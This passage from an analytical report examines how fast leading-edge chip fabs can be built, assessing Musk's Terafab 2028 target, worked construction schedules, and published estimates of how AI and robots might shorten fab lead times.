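Musk gave both target dates on a SpaceX call on 20 October 2026. He called them "very aggressive" and said only that volume production in the third or fourth quarter of 2028 was among the possible outcomes (Cherney, 2026, *SpaceX and Tesla's Terafab targets 2028 for volume chip production, Musk says*). The Texas Comptroller's *Recommendation for Approval for Limitation on Taxable Value of Property* (2026), which draws on the company's application, had already put the end of first-phase construction in 2028.

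Musk's target is a lead time of 23 to 28 months, counted from August 2026. TSMC's lead times were 36 to 38 months for its 2-nanometre fabs and 32 months for its Kumamoto fab. Rapidus had its building ready for a scanner after 15 months. At that pace, the Grimes County building would be ready for one in November 2027, leaving 8 to 13 months for tools and process work. TSMC usually takes a year for this work when the process is mature, but took 19 to 21 months in Hsinchu, where the process was new.

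The company's tax estimates suggest that many of the tools will not arrive until 2028, the year in which Musk wants volume production. For the part of the first phase in one school district, the Texas Comptroller lists a taxable value of $109 million in 2027, $2.6 billion in 2028 and $6.6 billion in 2029. Texas generally values property as it stands on 1 January, so about 60 percent of the 2029 value would be added during 2028. Taxable value differs from cost, but tools make up most of a fab's cost, so the pattern probably reflects when they arrive.

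The target date for the test chip is even more ambitious. Musk wants working SRAM 13 or 14 months after the research fab broke ground. Rapidus reportedly had no working SRAM cell 38 months after breaking ground.

### One owner for every step

Terafab is supposed to put chip design, mask making, wafer processing, packaging and testing on one site. TeraFab AI's *Project Description*, part of the application for state tax relief, says this will "materially reduce production cycle times". Musk, quoted by Wccftech, says a single building could make a mask, make and test the chip, then make a better mask, in "an incredibly fast recursive loop".

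This would shorten the steps before and after the fab. In the earlier illustration, computing and making masks took 15 days, processing wafers took 120 and packaging took 14. If common ownership halved everything except the processing, a trial would take about 135 days instead of 149, or about 10 percent less. If processing took only 15 days, saving the same two weeks would shorten the trial by a third.

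Intel's history is evidence against expecting more from keeping the work in-house. It has long designed its own chips and made its own masks, and it also packages and tests chips, yet its 10-nanometre process was three years late. Samsung already makes both logic and memory. Having everything in one building would be new, but Terafab will not start that way, because its research fab and its volume fab are 130 miles apart. To add memory, Terafab would also have to develop a second process, because Intel's licence covers only logic.

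A common owner could save more time by being its own customer. Samsung's Taylor fab lost about a year because it lacked a customer. Tesla and SpaceX can also design their first chips to work with some blocks switched off, which would let them use wafers whose yield an outside customer might reject.

### A licensed process

Licensing 14A would spare Terafab most of the research that takes up the early part of Wei's five to seven years. Intel is a better source for Terafab than IBM was for Rapidus, because Intel has production fabs that Terafab could copy and engineers who work in them.

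But Intel does not yet make 14A chips in volume, so Terafab would be copying an unfinished process. Intel took 20 months to go from first tools to volume production when it brought a new process to Leixlip, with its own staff and tool list. A licence gives Terafab the recipes and the right to use them. To get the time savings of Copy Exactly, Terafab would also need the same tools, access to Intel's data and many of Intel's people for a year or more. Cherney wrote in late October that the companies had not revealed how they would work together in practice.

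If TSMC rented part of the cleanroom and filled it with its own tools and staff, that part could open much sooner. This would be a good way to get more chips quickly, but it wouldn't show that a newcomer can develop a process faster.

### Spending before demand is certain

Money is Terafab's strongest advantage over other newcomers. SpaceX (2026) reported $100 billion in cash and marketable securities at the end of June. It also reported second-quarter capital spending of $18.4 billion, more than the stated cost of Terafab's first phase. The owners expect to need more chips than the world can make, according to Electrek (2026), so they have little reason to leave a finished building empty.

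Having cash on hand shortens the wait before groundbreaking, lets the company order tools before the building exists, and pays for spare capacity. Musk said on SpaceX's August call that the company was starting data centre projects with 20 gigawatts of power and cooling, expecting perhaps a quarter of them to finish late. Terafab could do the same by ordering extra tools of each type, so that one late delivery or breakdown does not stop the whole line. Spare capacity would not help if the manufacturing process failed, because every building would need the same fix.

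### A less clean cleanroom

On a podcast in January 2026, before the Terafab announcement, Musk said that modern fabs get cleanrooms wrong. He bet that Tesla would have a 2-nanometre fab where people could eat a cheeseburger and smoke a cigar, because the wafers would be isolated from the room at all times.

Existing fabs already do much of this with sealed wafer carriers. Relaxing the room's cleanliness standard further would save on fans and filters and shorten the two to four weeks of cleaning and certification. It might also let builders work closer to a running line. But technicians have to open tools to clean and repair them, and smoke or cooking vapour could then settle inside. The building's other requirements would stay the same. Overall, the change would probably save a few weeks, with some risk to yield.

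### Staff and tools

Sceptics have two reasons to agree with Wei's "no shortcuts". The first is a lack of experienced people. Zafar (2026), in *Musk's Terafab Scores 18 Year Intel Veteran As Foundry Manager*, reports that the project hired Gary Jiang, who had run Intel fabs in Arizona. Good managers can recruit others, but training takes time, and TSMC's first Arizona engineers trained for 12 to 18 months in a working fab. For Terafab's engineers to get the same training before the middle of 2028, most would have to start by early 2027. Intel's fabs are the obvious place to send them. Samsung is also hiring for the same kind of work in Taylor, which, like Terafab, is in central Texas.

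Tools are the other worry, especially EUV scanners. When asked on the October call whether SpaceX had ordered any scanners, Musk did not answer directly but thanked ASML and other suppliers for speeding up deliveries. Two weeks earlier, HardverFokusz.hu had reported that Terafab had placed orders with ASML, Lam Research, KLA and Tokyo Electron, but did not say what it had ordered. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk says ASML and other critical semiconductor equipment suppliers will expedite* also relays Musk's account, so it is not separate confirmation.

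If delivery takes the two years ASML quoted in 2021, a scanner ordered in October 2026 would arrive in October 2028, too late for Musk's target. Terafab therefore needs to have ordered scanners earlier, get them much faster, or take another customer's place in the queue. Suppliers may well agree to deliver sooner, since SpaceX can pay in advance and might become a very large customer. But moving Terafab up the queue would delay other buyers unless ASML builds more scanners.

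Supporters reply that Musk's companies have often built factories faster than their rivals thought possible. Tesla began building its Shanghai factory in January 2019 and delivered the first cars that same year. SpaceX's computing capacity grew from 400 megawatts to 1.4 gigawatts in the year to June 2026. These projects are good evidence that Terafab can put up a building quickly.

The Shanghai factory is much weaker evidence about the process, because it made a car that Tesla was already making in California. A closer comparison is Tesla's 4680 battery cell, which the company announced in 2020 with a new method of coating electrodes without solvent. Tesla was still trying to bring that method fully into production four years later.

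### What Colossus shows about speed

xAI built its Colossus data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, in 122 days in 2024, with 100,000 Nvidia processors. Nvidia, which gave that figure, said that only 19 of those days passed between the arrival of the first rack and the start of AI training. In a fab, the equivalent stage, from first tools to volume production, takes about a year at best.

| What made Colossus fast | What a leading-edge fab has instead |
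|---|---|
| An empty appliance factory to move into | A new building with floors that hardly vibrate |
| Racks of one basic design, assembled and tested before delivery | Up to 2,000 tools of many types, each with about 50 connections and weeks of testing |
| Each group of racks can compute as soon as it has power, cooling and a network | No finished wafers until every type of tool in the sequence works |
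| Gas turbines and batteries in place of a full grid connection | The same option for power, but also ultrapure water, pure gases and several kinds of exhaust |
| Faults that show up quickly and that a technician can fix by replacing a part | Faults that may appear only months later, in finished chips |
| Processors that Nvidia had already designed and TSMC had already made | A process that engineers still have to get working |

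Colossus was built quickly in large part because its building already existed, and an existing building helps a fab in a similar way. With a finished cleanroom, a proven process and tools on order, SK hynix planned to start its first wafers at M15X in about four months, almost exactly as long as Colossus took. Terafab has neither a finished cleanroom nor a proven process, and its tool orders are only partly public.

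Colossus is therefore a fair guide to how fast Musk's companies can manage contractors, bring in temporary power and fit out a site. These skills could cut months from the 15 to 20 that recent fabs needed before their first tools went in. On the same August call, Musk described data centres as "a trivial problem" compared with reusable rockets. If so, building one quickly is little evidence that the company can master a chipmaking process with more than a thousand steps.

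### Dates by which to judge it

| Date | Milestone | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| End of January 2027 | An EUV scanner reaches the Austin research fab | Estimate: 3.5 months to install, as at Rapidus, then a 50-day hot lot |
| May-June 2027 | Working SRAM test chip | Musk, October 2026 |
| November 2027 | First tools enter the Grimes County fab | Estimate: 15 months from groundbreaking, as at Rapidus |
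| Early September 2028 | The fab starts its first wafers for sale | Estimate: latest start for a 120-day cycle ending in December |
| July-December 2028 | Volume production | Musk, October 2026 |
| 2029 | Construction of the second phase starts | State documents |

The January date applies only if the test chip needs EUV. SRAM made on an older process would show that the research fab's tools work together, but not that Terafab can run 14A. The number of working cells will also matter.

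Terafab could miss its 2028 target and still reach volume production quickly. If it did so a year late, in the second half of 2029, the lead time would be 35 to 40 months. That is about what TSMC needed for its 2-nanometre fabs, and very fast for a company building its first fab.

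## A schedule worked out step by step, with and without automation

TSMC's first Arizona fab had a lead time of about 43 months, and Intel's Fab 52 took about 50. Samsung expects to need about 51 in Taylor if production starts in early 2027. The three average 48 months, a fair figure for a recent leading-edge project in the United States. Combining the best time yet achieved for each stage would give 27 months. With instant planning and plentiful skilled robots, the total might fall to 10 or 11 months, though that estimate is based mostly on assumptions.

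### Three schedules

Each cell in the table gives the months in which a stage runs, counted from groundbreaking. Negative numbers are months before groundbreaking. "A" marks an assumption and is followed by a plausible range for the stage's length in months.

| Stage | Typical recent US project | Best time yet demonstrated | Lower bound: instant planning, plentiful robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permits and design | −14 to 6 | −6 to 7 | Finished by 0 (A: 0-18) |
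| Delivery of the first EUV scanner | 0 to 24 (A: 12-24) | −9 to 15 (A: 12-24) | −18 to 6 (A: 12-24) |
| Shell | 0 to 15 (A: 12-18) | 0 to 10 (A: 8-12) | 0 to 4 (A: 3-6) |
| Cleanroom and utilities | 15 to 24 (A: 6-12) | 6 to 15 (A: 7-10) | 2 to 6 (A: 4-5) |
| Installing one complete set of tools | 24 to 34 (A: 8-12) | 15 to 19 (A: 3-6) | 6 to 8 (A: 1-3) |
| Trial wafers and corrections | 34 to 44 (A: 8-12) | 19 to 23 (A: 3-5) | 8 to 8.5 (A: 0.5-2) |
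| Packaging and life test | 44 to 46 | 23 to 25 | 8.5 to 10.5 |
| Customers' first wafers | 44 to 48 | 23 to 27 | 8.5 to 10 (A: 1-2) |
| **Critical path** | 15 + 9 + 10 + 10 + 4 = **48 months** | 15 + 4 + 4 + 4 = **27 months** | 6 + 2 + 0.5 + 2 = **10.5 months** (A: 8.5-16) |

The US project allows 24 months for building, which is Exyte's American average, and another 24 months after that, which matches the slow end of the range for TSMC's first Arizona fab. The split between shell and fit-out follows TSMC's third Arizona fab. TrendForce relayed a report that cleanroom and utility work there was unlikely to start before mid-to-late 2026, 14 to 20 months after groundbreaking. Ten months of trials leave time for two full runs at the ordinary 120 days each or four hot lots, with almost a month to analyse each.

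**The best times** come from Rapidus, which had its building ready for a scanner in 15 months, and TSMC, which took 12 months for the rest in Kumamoto. TSMC took 11 to 13 months for the same stage in Kaohsiung, based on Wei's statement on its January 2026 call that both 2-nanometre sites had reached high-volume production in the last quarter of 2025. These totals are measured, but how each one divides into steps is assumed.

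No project has yet achieved both times. Kaohsiung also had help from Hsinchu, where engineers had been installing tools and running the same process for eight months before Kaohsiung received its first tools. For the first fab on a new process, Hsinchu's 19 to 21 months is the better figure. Adding 15 months of building gives 34 to 36 months, close to the 36 to 38 that TSMC needed. The average fab in VerWey's data took only 22 months, but most of those fabs ran older and much shorter processes.

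The lower bound is six months of building. About ten weeks of that is spent waiting for concrete to harden, pipes to flush and the cleanroom to pass its checks, which leaves 16 weeks for all the digging, lifting, welding and wiring. To build this fast, robots would have to work faster than people or fit more work into the same space.

Two months for the tools is also optimistic. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC brings its most advanced chipmaking node to the US yet* reports that some tools take hours or days to install and tune, but Rapidus needed three and a half months for its first scanner. A fab cannot finish a leading-edge wafer without a scanner. The wafer times are Rapidus's unproven targets of 15 days for a hot lot and 50 days for a standard lot.

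More than half of the possible saving needs no new technology. Cutting the schedule from 48 months to 27 saves 21 months, and companies have already achieved each part of that saving somewhere. Robots and instant planning would save another 16 or 17 months.

The lower bound applies to a process that already works in another fab. The earlier illustration used six rounds of corrections for an unfinished process, which would take three months at 15 days a round or ten months at 50 days a round. The total would then be 13 to 21 months, or longer if the process had a fault that engineers could not fix in six rounds.

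### When a different step sets the date

In the US schedule, the life test ends two months before the customers' wafers come out, so shortening it would save no time. In the lower-bound schedule, the wafers come out in month 10 and the test ends half a month later. The test therefore determines the opening date, even though it takes no longer than in the US schedule.

The scanner's delivery date matters far more. The lower bound holds only if the company orders the scanner 18 months before groundbreaking or takes over another customer's order. If it orders on the day it breaks ground and waits the two years that ASML quoted in 2021, the scanner arrives in month 24 and production starts in month 28 or 29. The robots would have finished the building a year and a half before the scanner arrived. A company that used today's methods but ordered its scanner nine months before groundbreaking could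 open slightly sooner than this automated fab.

### Four kinds of remaining time

Part of the lower bound is ordinary work, which better machines could keep shortening until they got in each other's way. The rest is time spent waiting, and the lower bound excludes some further waits, such as those for permits and scanner orders.

| Kind of time | Examples | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Physical processes | Concrete hardening, impurities seeping out of new pipes, films growing on wafers | Different materials or process steps |
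| Tests that must run for a set time | The 1,000-hour life test | A shorter standard, or customers who accept results from an identical fab |
| Queues | Scanner orders, wafers waiting for busy tools | Spare capacity, or an earlier order |
| Human decisions | Permits, export approvals, customers' orders | Faster decisions, or decisions taken in advance |

The time taken by physical processes is the hardest to cut, because engineers have to test any faster material or process step before using it. That testing is worth doing once for many fabs, but it could easily delay the first one.

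Customers could avoid waiting for the fixed-length life tests by accepting results from another fab running the same process. They could then take their wafers in month 10, as soon as they came out. This would save only about two weeks, because the wafers would be on the critical path again.

A company can shorten some waits by spending more. By Rapidus's figures, the customers' wafers in the US schedule spend at least 70 of their 120 days waiting, and extra tools would reduce that time. A company can also pay for an earlier place in the queue for scanners, but the queue would get shorter for everyone only if ASML and its suppliers produced more.

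Human decisions could take longer than all the other steps in the lower bound combined. *Streamlining the Permitting Process for Fab Construction*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a 2017 White House report that put permitting at 12 to 18 months for larger fabs. AI could draft an application in hours and catch errors that would have sent it back, but officials would still have to review it, and residents would need time to read it and object. Some of that delay protects people who live near the plant, and the schedule does not show the protection they would lose if it were removed.

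A law can also delay production at a finished fab. In April 2025 Taiwan's parliament barred TSMC from taking its most advanced process abroad, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC starts construction its 1.6nm and 2nm-capable U.S. fab*. TSMC broke ground on its third Arizona fab the same month. Under the article's interpretation of the law, TSMC may make 2-nanometre chips there once A14 is in production in Taiwan, which the company expects in late 2028. If robots had built the fab in 10 or 11 months, it would have been ready in early 2026, but TSMC might then have had to wait more than two years for permission to run the process the fab was built for.

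### The formula for partial speed-up

A simple formula shows how much a project gains when only part of it gets faster. If a share p of the schedule becomes s times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole project becomes

S = 1/((1 − p) + p/s)

times faster. Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much a program gains from extra processors.

Suppose automation makes 60 percent of a 48-month schedule ten times faster. The other 40 percent still takes 19.2 months, and the automated part shrinks from 28.8 months to 2.9. The total is about 22 months, so the overall speedup, S, is about 2.2. Even if the automated part took no time, the project would need about 19 months.

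| Share made faster | Twice as fast | 10 times | 100 times | No time at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 percent | 38 months | 31 months | 29 months | 29 months |
| 60 percent | 34 months | 22 months | 19 months | 19 months |
| 80 percent | 29 months | 13 months | 10 months | 10 months |

Once automated work runs about ten times faster, speeding it up further hardly shortens the schedule, and automating a larger share of the work helps more. Making 80 percent of the schedule ten times faster brings the total to 13 months, which is shorter than if 60 percent of it took no time at all.

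The formula can also be used to estimate how much a published gain would shorten the schedule. Shilov reports that, according to TSMC, better cooperation between its research and production teams made technology transfer 20 percent faster for N2 than for N3. TSMC did not say how long a transfer takes. If the gain means 20 percent less time, and applies to the ten months of trials in the US schedule, it would save two months and bring the total to 46 months.

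### Where the formula misleads

In the formula, p has to be a share of the critical path, not of the labour or the cost. Building takes half of the US schedule, so if p is 50 percent and robots build ten times faster, the formula gives 26 months. But the scanner, ordered at groundbreaking, still arrives in month 24, so the fab still opens in month 48. If the company orders the scanner a year earlier, the fab opens in month 36.

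The formula can also understate how useful automation is, because it includes every step, even those that automation could eliminate. Suppose the 19 months that automation cannot speed up include a four-month trial run. If a simulation is good enough to replace that run, the minimum falls to 15 months. The formula still works if the trial run is counted in the automated share, p, but p then depends on how good the simulation is, which nobody knows in advance.

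Starting a step earlier saves time even if no step gets faster. In the US schedule, crews begin fitting out the cleanroom in month 15, when the shell is complete. If they began in month 9 in the finished parts of the building, the tools could go in six months sooner. The fab would then open in month 42, provided the scanner also arrived six months sooner. Every step would take as long as before, so s would be 1 and the formula would give no gain.

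AI could make this kind of overlap safer by finding design errors before construction. That might save months on the schedule, even if the software shortened the design work itself by only minutes.

### Lead time and building rate

Automation can shorten each fab's lead time without changing the building rate (the number of fabs a company or country starts each year), or change the building rate without shortening the lead time. In a small example of both cases, three companies break ground on their first fabs in month 0 and start more every 12 months. Each fab can process 25,000 wafers a month and, for simplicity, reaches full output as soon as it opens.

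| Month | One fab a year, 48-month lead time | Four fabs a year, 48-month lead time | One fab a year, 24-month lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0 | 0 | 25,000 |
| 36 | 0 | 0 | 50,000 |
| 48 | 25,000 | 100,000 | 75,000 |
| 60 | 50,000 | 200,000 | 100,000 |

Starting four fabs a year gives four times the output of starting one, but the first chips still come out in month 48. The company with the shorter lead time has chips two years earlier, then falls behind because it builds fewer fabs. Only lead time matters to someone who needs chips in three years, but the building rate matters more for total output over ten years.

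The number of factories TSMC builds each year has recently changed much more than the time it takes to build one. Taipei Times (2025) reports that the company built an average of three a year from 2017 to 2020 and five a year from 2021 to 2024, and planned nine for 2025, including one for packaging. But Wei still says a fab takes two to three years to build. In January 2026 he told analysts that the $52-56 billion TSMC planned to invest that year would add almost nothing to output in 2026 and only a little in 2027. The company was counting on the investment to raise output in 2028 and 2029.

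To get more wafers before then, TSMC is raising the productivity of its existing fabs and converting some 5-nanometre lines to 3-nanometre. Shilov reports that the 3-nanometre process can use 85 to 90 percent of the 5-nanometre tools. A conversion therefore avoids constructing a building and most of the tool installation, but it reduces 5-nanometre output.

A higher building rate means more projects under way at once. By Little's law, if each fab takes three years, five starts a year mean 15 projects in progress, and nine mean 27. TSMC's Kaohsiung site had several phases under way at once in March 2025. According to a TSMC release on SemiWiki, crews were installing tools in the first phase, had just finished the structure of the second and were starting on the third. The fourth and fifth passed their environmental reviews that month.

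Robots that barely change when a single fab opens can still let the industry build more fabs each year. In the earlier example, drilling and layout robots saved 3 percent of the labour on a fab, too little to noticeably shorten its schedule. Over 33 fabs, the same saving would free enough labour to build another. Semiconductor Digest reported an industry forecast of 18 new fab projects worldwide in 2025. At that rate, the saved labour would be enough for one extra fab about every two years, if labour were the only limit.

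## Estimates of what superhuman AI and robots could do

Published estimates of what advanced AI would do for chipmaking range from leading-edge capacity growing a few percentage points faster each year to the whole industrial economy, including fabs, doubling about once a year. Some of this gap reflects disagreement about fabs, but much of it comes from measuring different things over different periods.

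### Office work at ten times human speed

An estimate at the low end comes from an engineer who develops AI models for a Samsung fab in the United States. The engineer estimates that if AI could do all the office work people now do on computers, ten times as fast, capacity for 7-nanometre and newer chips would grow by 16.8 to 18.2 percent a year instead of 14, and capacity for all chips by 8.4 to 9.1 percent instead of 7. The obstacles to faster growth are the supply of EUV scanners, trials on real wafers, construction work, and physical waits such as for concrete to harden.

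The engineer thinks capable humanoid robots would not change the estimate. Fabs already automate nearly everything except maintenance and repair, and people can train for entry-level technician jobs in 8 to 10 weeks. A robot that mixed up two similar seals could cause enormous losses, so chipmakers would test it for months before trusting it. These are good reasons to expect little from robots in a running fab, but they apply less to construction sites, where a shortage of people who could install tools delayed TSMC in Arizona.

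The engineer has spent more than three years putting AI into fabs, so the list of obstacles should be taken seriously. But the engineer doesn't calculate the growth figures from that list, and calls the figures "ultimately a guess". The engineer also gives ASML's output as about 65 EUV scanners a quarter in one place and 65 a year in another, but means the yearly figure.

The estimate is for growth over the next two to three years, not for lead time. In the worked schedule, a typical American fab opens 48 months after groundbreaking, and even the best times so far add up to 27 months. Hardly any fab started after the AI arrived could add output within three years, so growth could stay close to 14 percent for that long even if new fabs took half as long to build.

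If the same AI were applied to the worked schedule, the engineer thinks better planning would shorten construction by three to six months. Instant wafer analysis would cut another two or three months from the ten months of trials. With a total saving of five to nine months, the fab would open between months 39 and 43, provided the company also ordered its scanner earlier.

If world capacity grows by 14 percent a year, finishing every project five to nine months sooner would make capacity 6 to 10 percent higher on any given date. The engineer's growth rates give 8 to 11 percent more capacity after three years, so the engineer's guess looks about right for AI that does only office work, though the agreement is partly luck. In the schedule, the gain comes once, and growth then returns to 14 percent a year unless companies also start more fabs.

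### Epoch AI's four to five years

Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that building a new leading-edge fab takes four to five years and that a major upgrade of an existing one takes about two. Both estimates run from when investors can credibly commit to the project to somewhere between the first chips and full capacity. The estimate for a new fab includes about three years of construction, as expected for TSMC in Arizona, plus permits and preparation. The estimate for an upgrade includes 12 to 18 months of waiting for tools, plus the time to install them and reach good yield.

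The four to five years fit the typical American project in the worked schedule, which takes 48 months from groundbreaking, or 62 months with the 14 months of design that come first. Counting from before groundbreaking makes much more difference to the automated fab, because its company has to order a scanner 18 months before groundbreaking.

| Schedule | From groundbreaking to production | From the first commitment to production |
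|---|---|---|
| Typical recent US project | 48 months | 62 months |
| Best times yet demonstrated | 27 months | 36 months |
| Instant planning, plentiful robots | 10.5 months | 28.5 months |

Robots and instant planning would save 16.5 months over the best current practice when counted from groundbreaking, but only 7.5 months when counted from the first commitment. Upgrading an existing fab would require the same scanner and take just as long, so a company with such robots would lose no time by building a new one.

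Epoch AI argues that each tenfold increase in computing adds about a year of lead time. A small project can rent processors, a larger one needs a new data centre, and one costing around $300 billion needs new fabs. If investors wait to see the returns before paying for the next tenfold increase, growth slows. If recent trends continued, a trillion-dollar computing cluster would be built around 2030, but Epoch AI expects longer lead times to delay it to about 2035.

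Epoch AI thinks lead times couldn't shrink enough to prevent this, although it allows that the effect might be half as large as its estimate. It mentions early permits, massive upfront spending and robots as ways to save time, but calls the effects of automation very speculative and doesn't try to calculate them.

The slowdown depends at least as much on investors' caution as on how long fabs take to build. A company can avoid much of the delay by starting its next fab before the last one opens. TSMC has broken ground on five fabs in Phoenix, though only one is in production. Epoch AI is probably right that few investors would finance a thousandfold increase in one step, but it is less clear that they would wait for each fab to open before paying for another.

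*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), by Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders, listed ten conditions for AI to transform the economy by 2043. It gave one of them, a massive expansion of chip and power production, a 46 percent chance if the earlier conditions held. The essay is now mainly of historical interest, since TSMC alone has raised its planned Arizona investment from $40 billion to $265 billion. The forecast's twenty-year period is also long enough to build four fabs one after another at Epoch AI's pace.

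### Turning delay into cost

Epoch AI also has an economic model of automation, *GATE* (2025), in which anyone can expand the world's computing capacity quickly by paying much more for it. In simplified notation, the cost of each unit of new capacity, as a multiple of its ordinary price, is

((1 + ag)ⁿ − 1) / (nag),

where g is the capacity added in a year as a share of the existing stock. The exponent n sets how steeply the cost rises, and a is a timescale in years. Epoch AI sets n at 4, because the supply chain for AI chips is hard to expand, and a at 2 years. The timescale comes from VerWey's regional averages for building a fab, which run from 1.6 to 2.2 years. The table shows the cost multiple for the default timescale and for the two ends of Epoch AI's range.

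| Capacity added in a year | Timescale of 1 year | 2 years (default) | 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| 25 percent | 1.4 | 2.0 | 3.8 |
| 50 percent | 2.0 | 3.8 | 10 |
| 100 percent | 3.8 | 10 | 39 |

Adding as much capacity within a year as already exists would cost ten times the ordinary price. If faster building halved the timescale, companies could expand twice as fast for the same premium, because the premium depends on the timescale (a) multiplied by the growth rate (g). But the timescale is a fixed setting, so a simulation in which AI takes over most work still uses the fab-building times of 1990 to 2020. VerWey's averages also cover all kinds of fabs. Recent leading-edge fabs have taken three to four years, which would put the timescale near the top of the range.

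The formula is reasonable for a world short of tools and skilled people, but it describes a single fab poorly. In the model, a company that pays ten times the price gets its capacity without waiting, whereas a real company would still have to wait for the concrete to harden and the wafers to go through the line. Epoch AI acknowledges that the model does not represent such sequences of waits very explicitly. It also considers the model's finding that the best policy would be to invest $25 trillion in AI immediately dubious.

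### Better-directed workers

The opposing case starts from robots that build more robots. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note from Forethought, a group that studies the consequences of advanced AI, describes three stages. AI first directs human workers, then robots replace the workers, and finally very small machines build almost anything. Forethought describes the note as rough and says it has limited confidence in the methods and conclusions.

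In the first stage, workers would wear cameras and microphones, and AI would advise each of them as they work. Forethought estimates that this would make workers about twice as productive and that better management would make firms about three times as productive. People moving from office jobs to manual work would double the manual workforce. Multiplied together, these gains would raise physical output about tenfold.

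For one fab, the first two gains matter most. Dividing 30 million hours of construction work by six leaves 5 million, which 6,000 people could finish in five months. With another ten weeks of unavoidable waiting, the building would be ready in a little over seven months, compared with six months for the robots in the worked schedule.

But the threefold gain from management is the gap between average firms and the best ones, and the companies that build leading-edge fabs are already among the best. Exyte's averages suggest a more realistic gain of less than twofold, since construction takes less than twice as long in the United States as in Taiwan. Doubling productivity would cut the work to 15 million hours, or 15 months for 6,000 people, which is how long Rapidus took to get its building ready for a scanner. Having AI direct the work would probably bring slow builders up to the best current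 pace, but not take the best builders far beyond it.

### Robots that double every year

In Forethought's second stage, the number of robots doubles about once a year at first. This is based partly on a calculation that American manufacturers could in principle reproduce their buildings and machines in two years, because the value they add each year is about half of what those are worth. Forethought assumes that better direction by AI would cut this to a year or less.

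A fab does worse on the same test. One that starts 25,000 wafers a month and sells them for $20,000 to $30,000 each would take in $6 billion to $9 billion a year. If it cost $20 billion to build, it would need about 2.2 to 3.3 years to earn that back, before paying for materials. Forethought also assumes that an ordinary new factory takes one to two years to build and that a very ambitious one takes less than a year, which no leading-edge fab has come close to.

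Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes three ways AI could speed up its own development: writing better software, designing better chips, and building more chips. Building more chips is the slowest because it requires new fabs, which take years. Forethought still gives it about an 80 percent chance of accelerating by itself once AI and robots do all the work, leaving aside regulation and conflict.

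The conclusion that progress could then become fast depends on earlier gains shortening later delays. AI would first improve software, then the better AI would improve chip design, and by the time fabs limited progress, AI would have found faster ways to build them. That is plausible, but Forethought doesn't estimate how many months a fab would take. It notes that automating the final assembly of a fab involves a much shorter delay than automating "the machines that make the machines that make the EUV machines". The wait for a scanner in the worked schedule is an example of this longer delay.

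The supply of robots would not hold up fab builders for long. Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* that companies made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. If demand jumped at the end of 2027, they think it would clearly be feasible to make 1.5 million to 3 million a year by the end of 2030. Equipping 18 fab projects with 6,000 robots each would take only 108,000. The robots would also be easier to mass-produce than chips, because their precision gears need only micrometre tolerances and no cleanroom. Teaching the robots to do hookup is a harder problem than making enough of them.

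### An economy that doubles faster than a fab opens

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), by Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, presents the most developed version of the case for fast growth. Using US government tables of what each industry buys from every other, Binder estimates that output would double roughly every year with 2017 production methods if robots and AI did all the work and the economy reinvested everything it produced.

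The technical version, *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, includes construction delays. Binder assumes that capital spent on buildings takes six months on average to become useful, and capital spent on equipment takes one month. With these delays and the longer working hours of a national emergency, the economy in this model doubles every 14 months. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* starts from today's economy, which makes too few machines and too little metal to grow that fast, so the first doubling of energy production takes four to five years.

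These delays apply to buildings and equipment in general, and fabs take longer. By Binder's rule of thumb, the delay is about half the construction time, so a fab with a lead time of 27 months would have a delay of 13 or 14 months. In an economy that doubles every 14 months, that delay makes the capital in a fab about 1.9 times as costly as capital that is useful immediately. For a building with a six-month delay, the multiple is 1.3. The higher cost of fabs would hardly affect the growth of the whole economy, since Binder finds that it would still double in a little over two years even if robots and computing cost ten times as much.

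Readers of the first part raised the same objection. One expected leading-edge chips to be the main limit on doubling the economy each year. Binder had not investigated the question in detail, but replied that chips make up a small part of the capital and that companies could compensate for long lead times by expanding the chipmaking industry. The reader answered that it was far from clear that more spending could expand such a complex industry fast enough.

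Binder's reply works in theory if companies build far ahead of demand. With a lead time of 27 months, new fabs would have to suit an economy nearly four times as large as the one in which they broke ground. With a lead time of 48 months, it would be more than ten times as large. Binder's calculation assumes that investors would pay for that capacity years before anyone could use it, while Epoch AI expects them to wait for evidence of returns.

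| Estimate | What AI and robots can do | Result | Premise that carries it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung engineer | All office work, ten times faster; robots add little | Leading-edge capacity grows 17-18 percent a year instead of 14 | Tools and wafer trials cannot speed up much |
| Epoch AI | No specific level of automation | 4-5 years for a new fab, 2 for an upgrade | Investors wait for returns before the next increase |
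| *GATE* | A growing share of all work | Fast expansion is possible at a steeply rising price | Money can replace waiting |
| Forethought | All physical work | Robots double in about a year at first | Complex factories can go up in a year or less |
| Binder | All work, with 2017 production methods | Output doubles in well under two years, after a slower start | Companies build far ahead of demand |

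### Whether simulation can replace trials

The Samsung engineer doubts that AI could predict yield without real wafers, because process steps interact and some faults appear only at high volume. Accurate yield simulations would make the engineer reconsider, but the engineer thinks they would require an essentially perfect simulation of physics at the nanometre scale. For comparison, the engineer says that nobody can fully simulate waves on a beach.

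A simulation can be useful without predicting where every atom goes. Process engineers need to know only which settings give good chips, just as harbour engineers need to know only how high the waves are likely to be. The quantum effects the engineer also mentions are not a decisive objection, since chip designers already calculate the currents that leak through thin insulation by quantum tunnelling. Faults that nobody has thought to include in the simulation are the more serious problem, and published work on simulation has not solved it.

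The time that could be saved depends on the process and on the speed of the line. In the typical American schedule, eliminating all ten months of trials would still leave 38 months. More could be saved on an unfinished process that needs six rounds of corrections. If simulation replaced three of those rounds, it would save about a year when wafers take 120 days to go through the line, five months when they take 50 days, and only a month and a half when they take 15.

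The engineer is probably right that real trials will still be needed, but overstates their effect on the opening date. A robot-built fab that moves wafers through quickly and uses a proven process would spend about two weeks on these trials.

### Whether tool supply sets the pace

The supply of tools is a better reason to doubt the fast estimates. Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, expects the toolmaker ASML to be the main constraint on the growth of AI computing by 2030 (*Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, 2026 interview).

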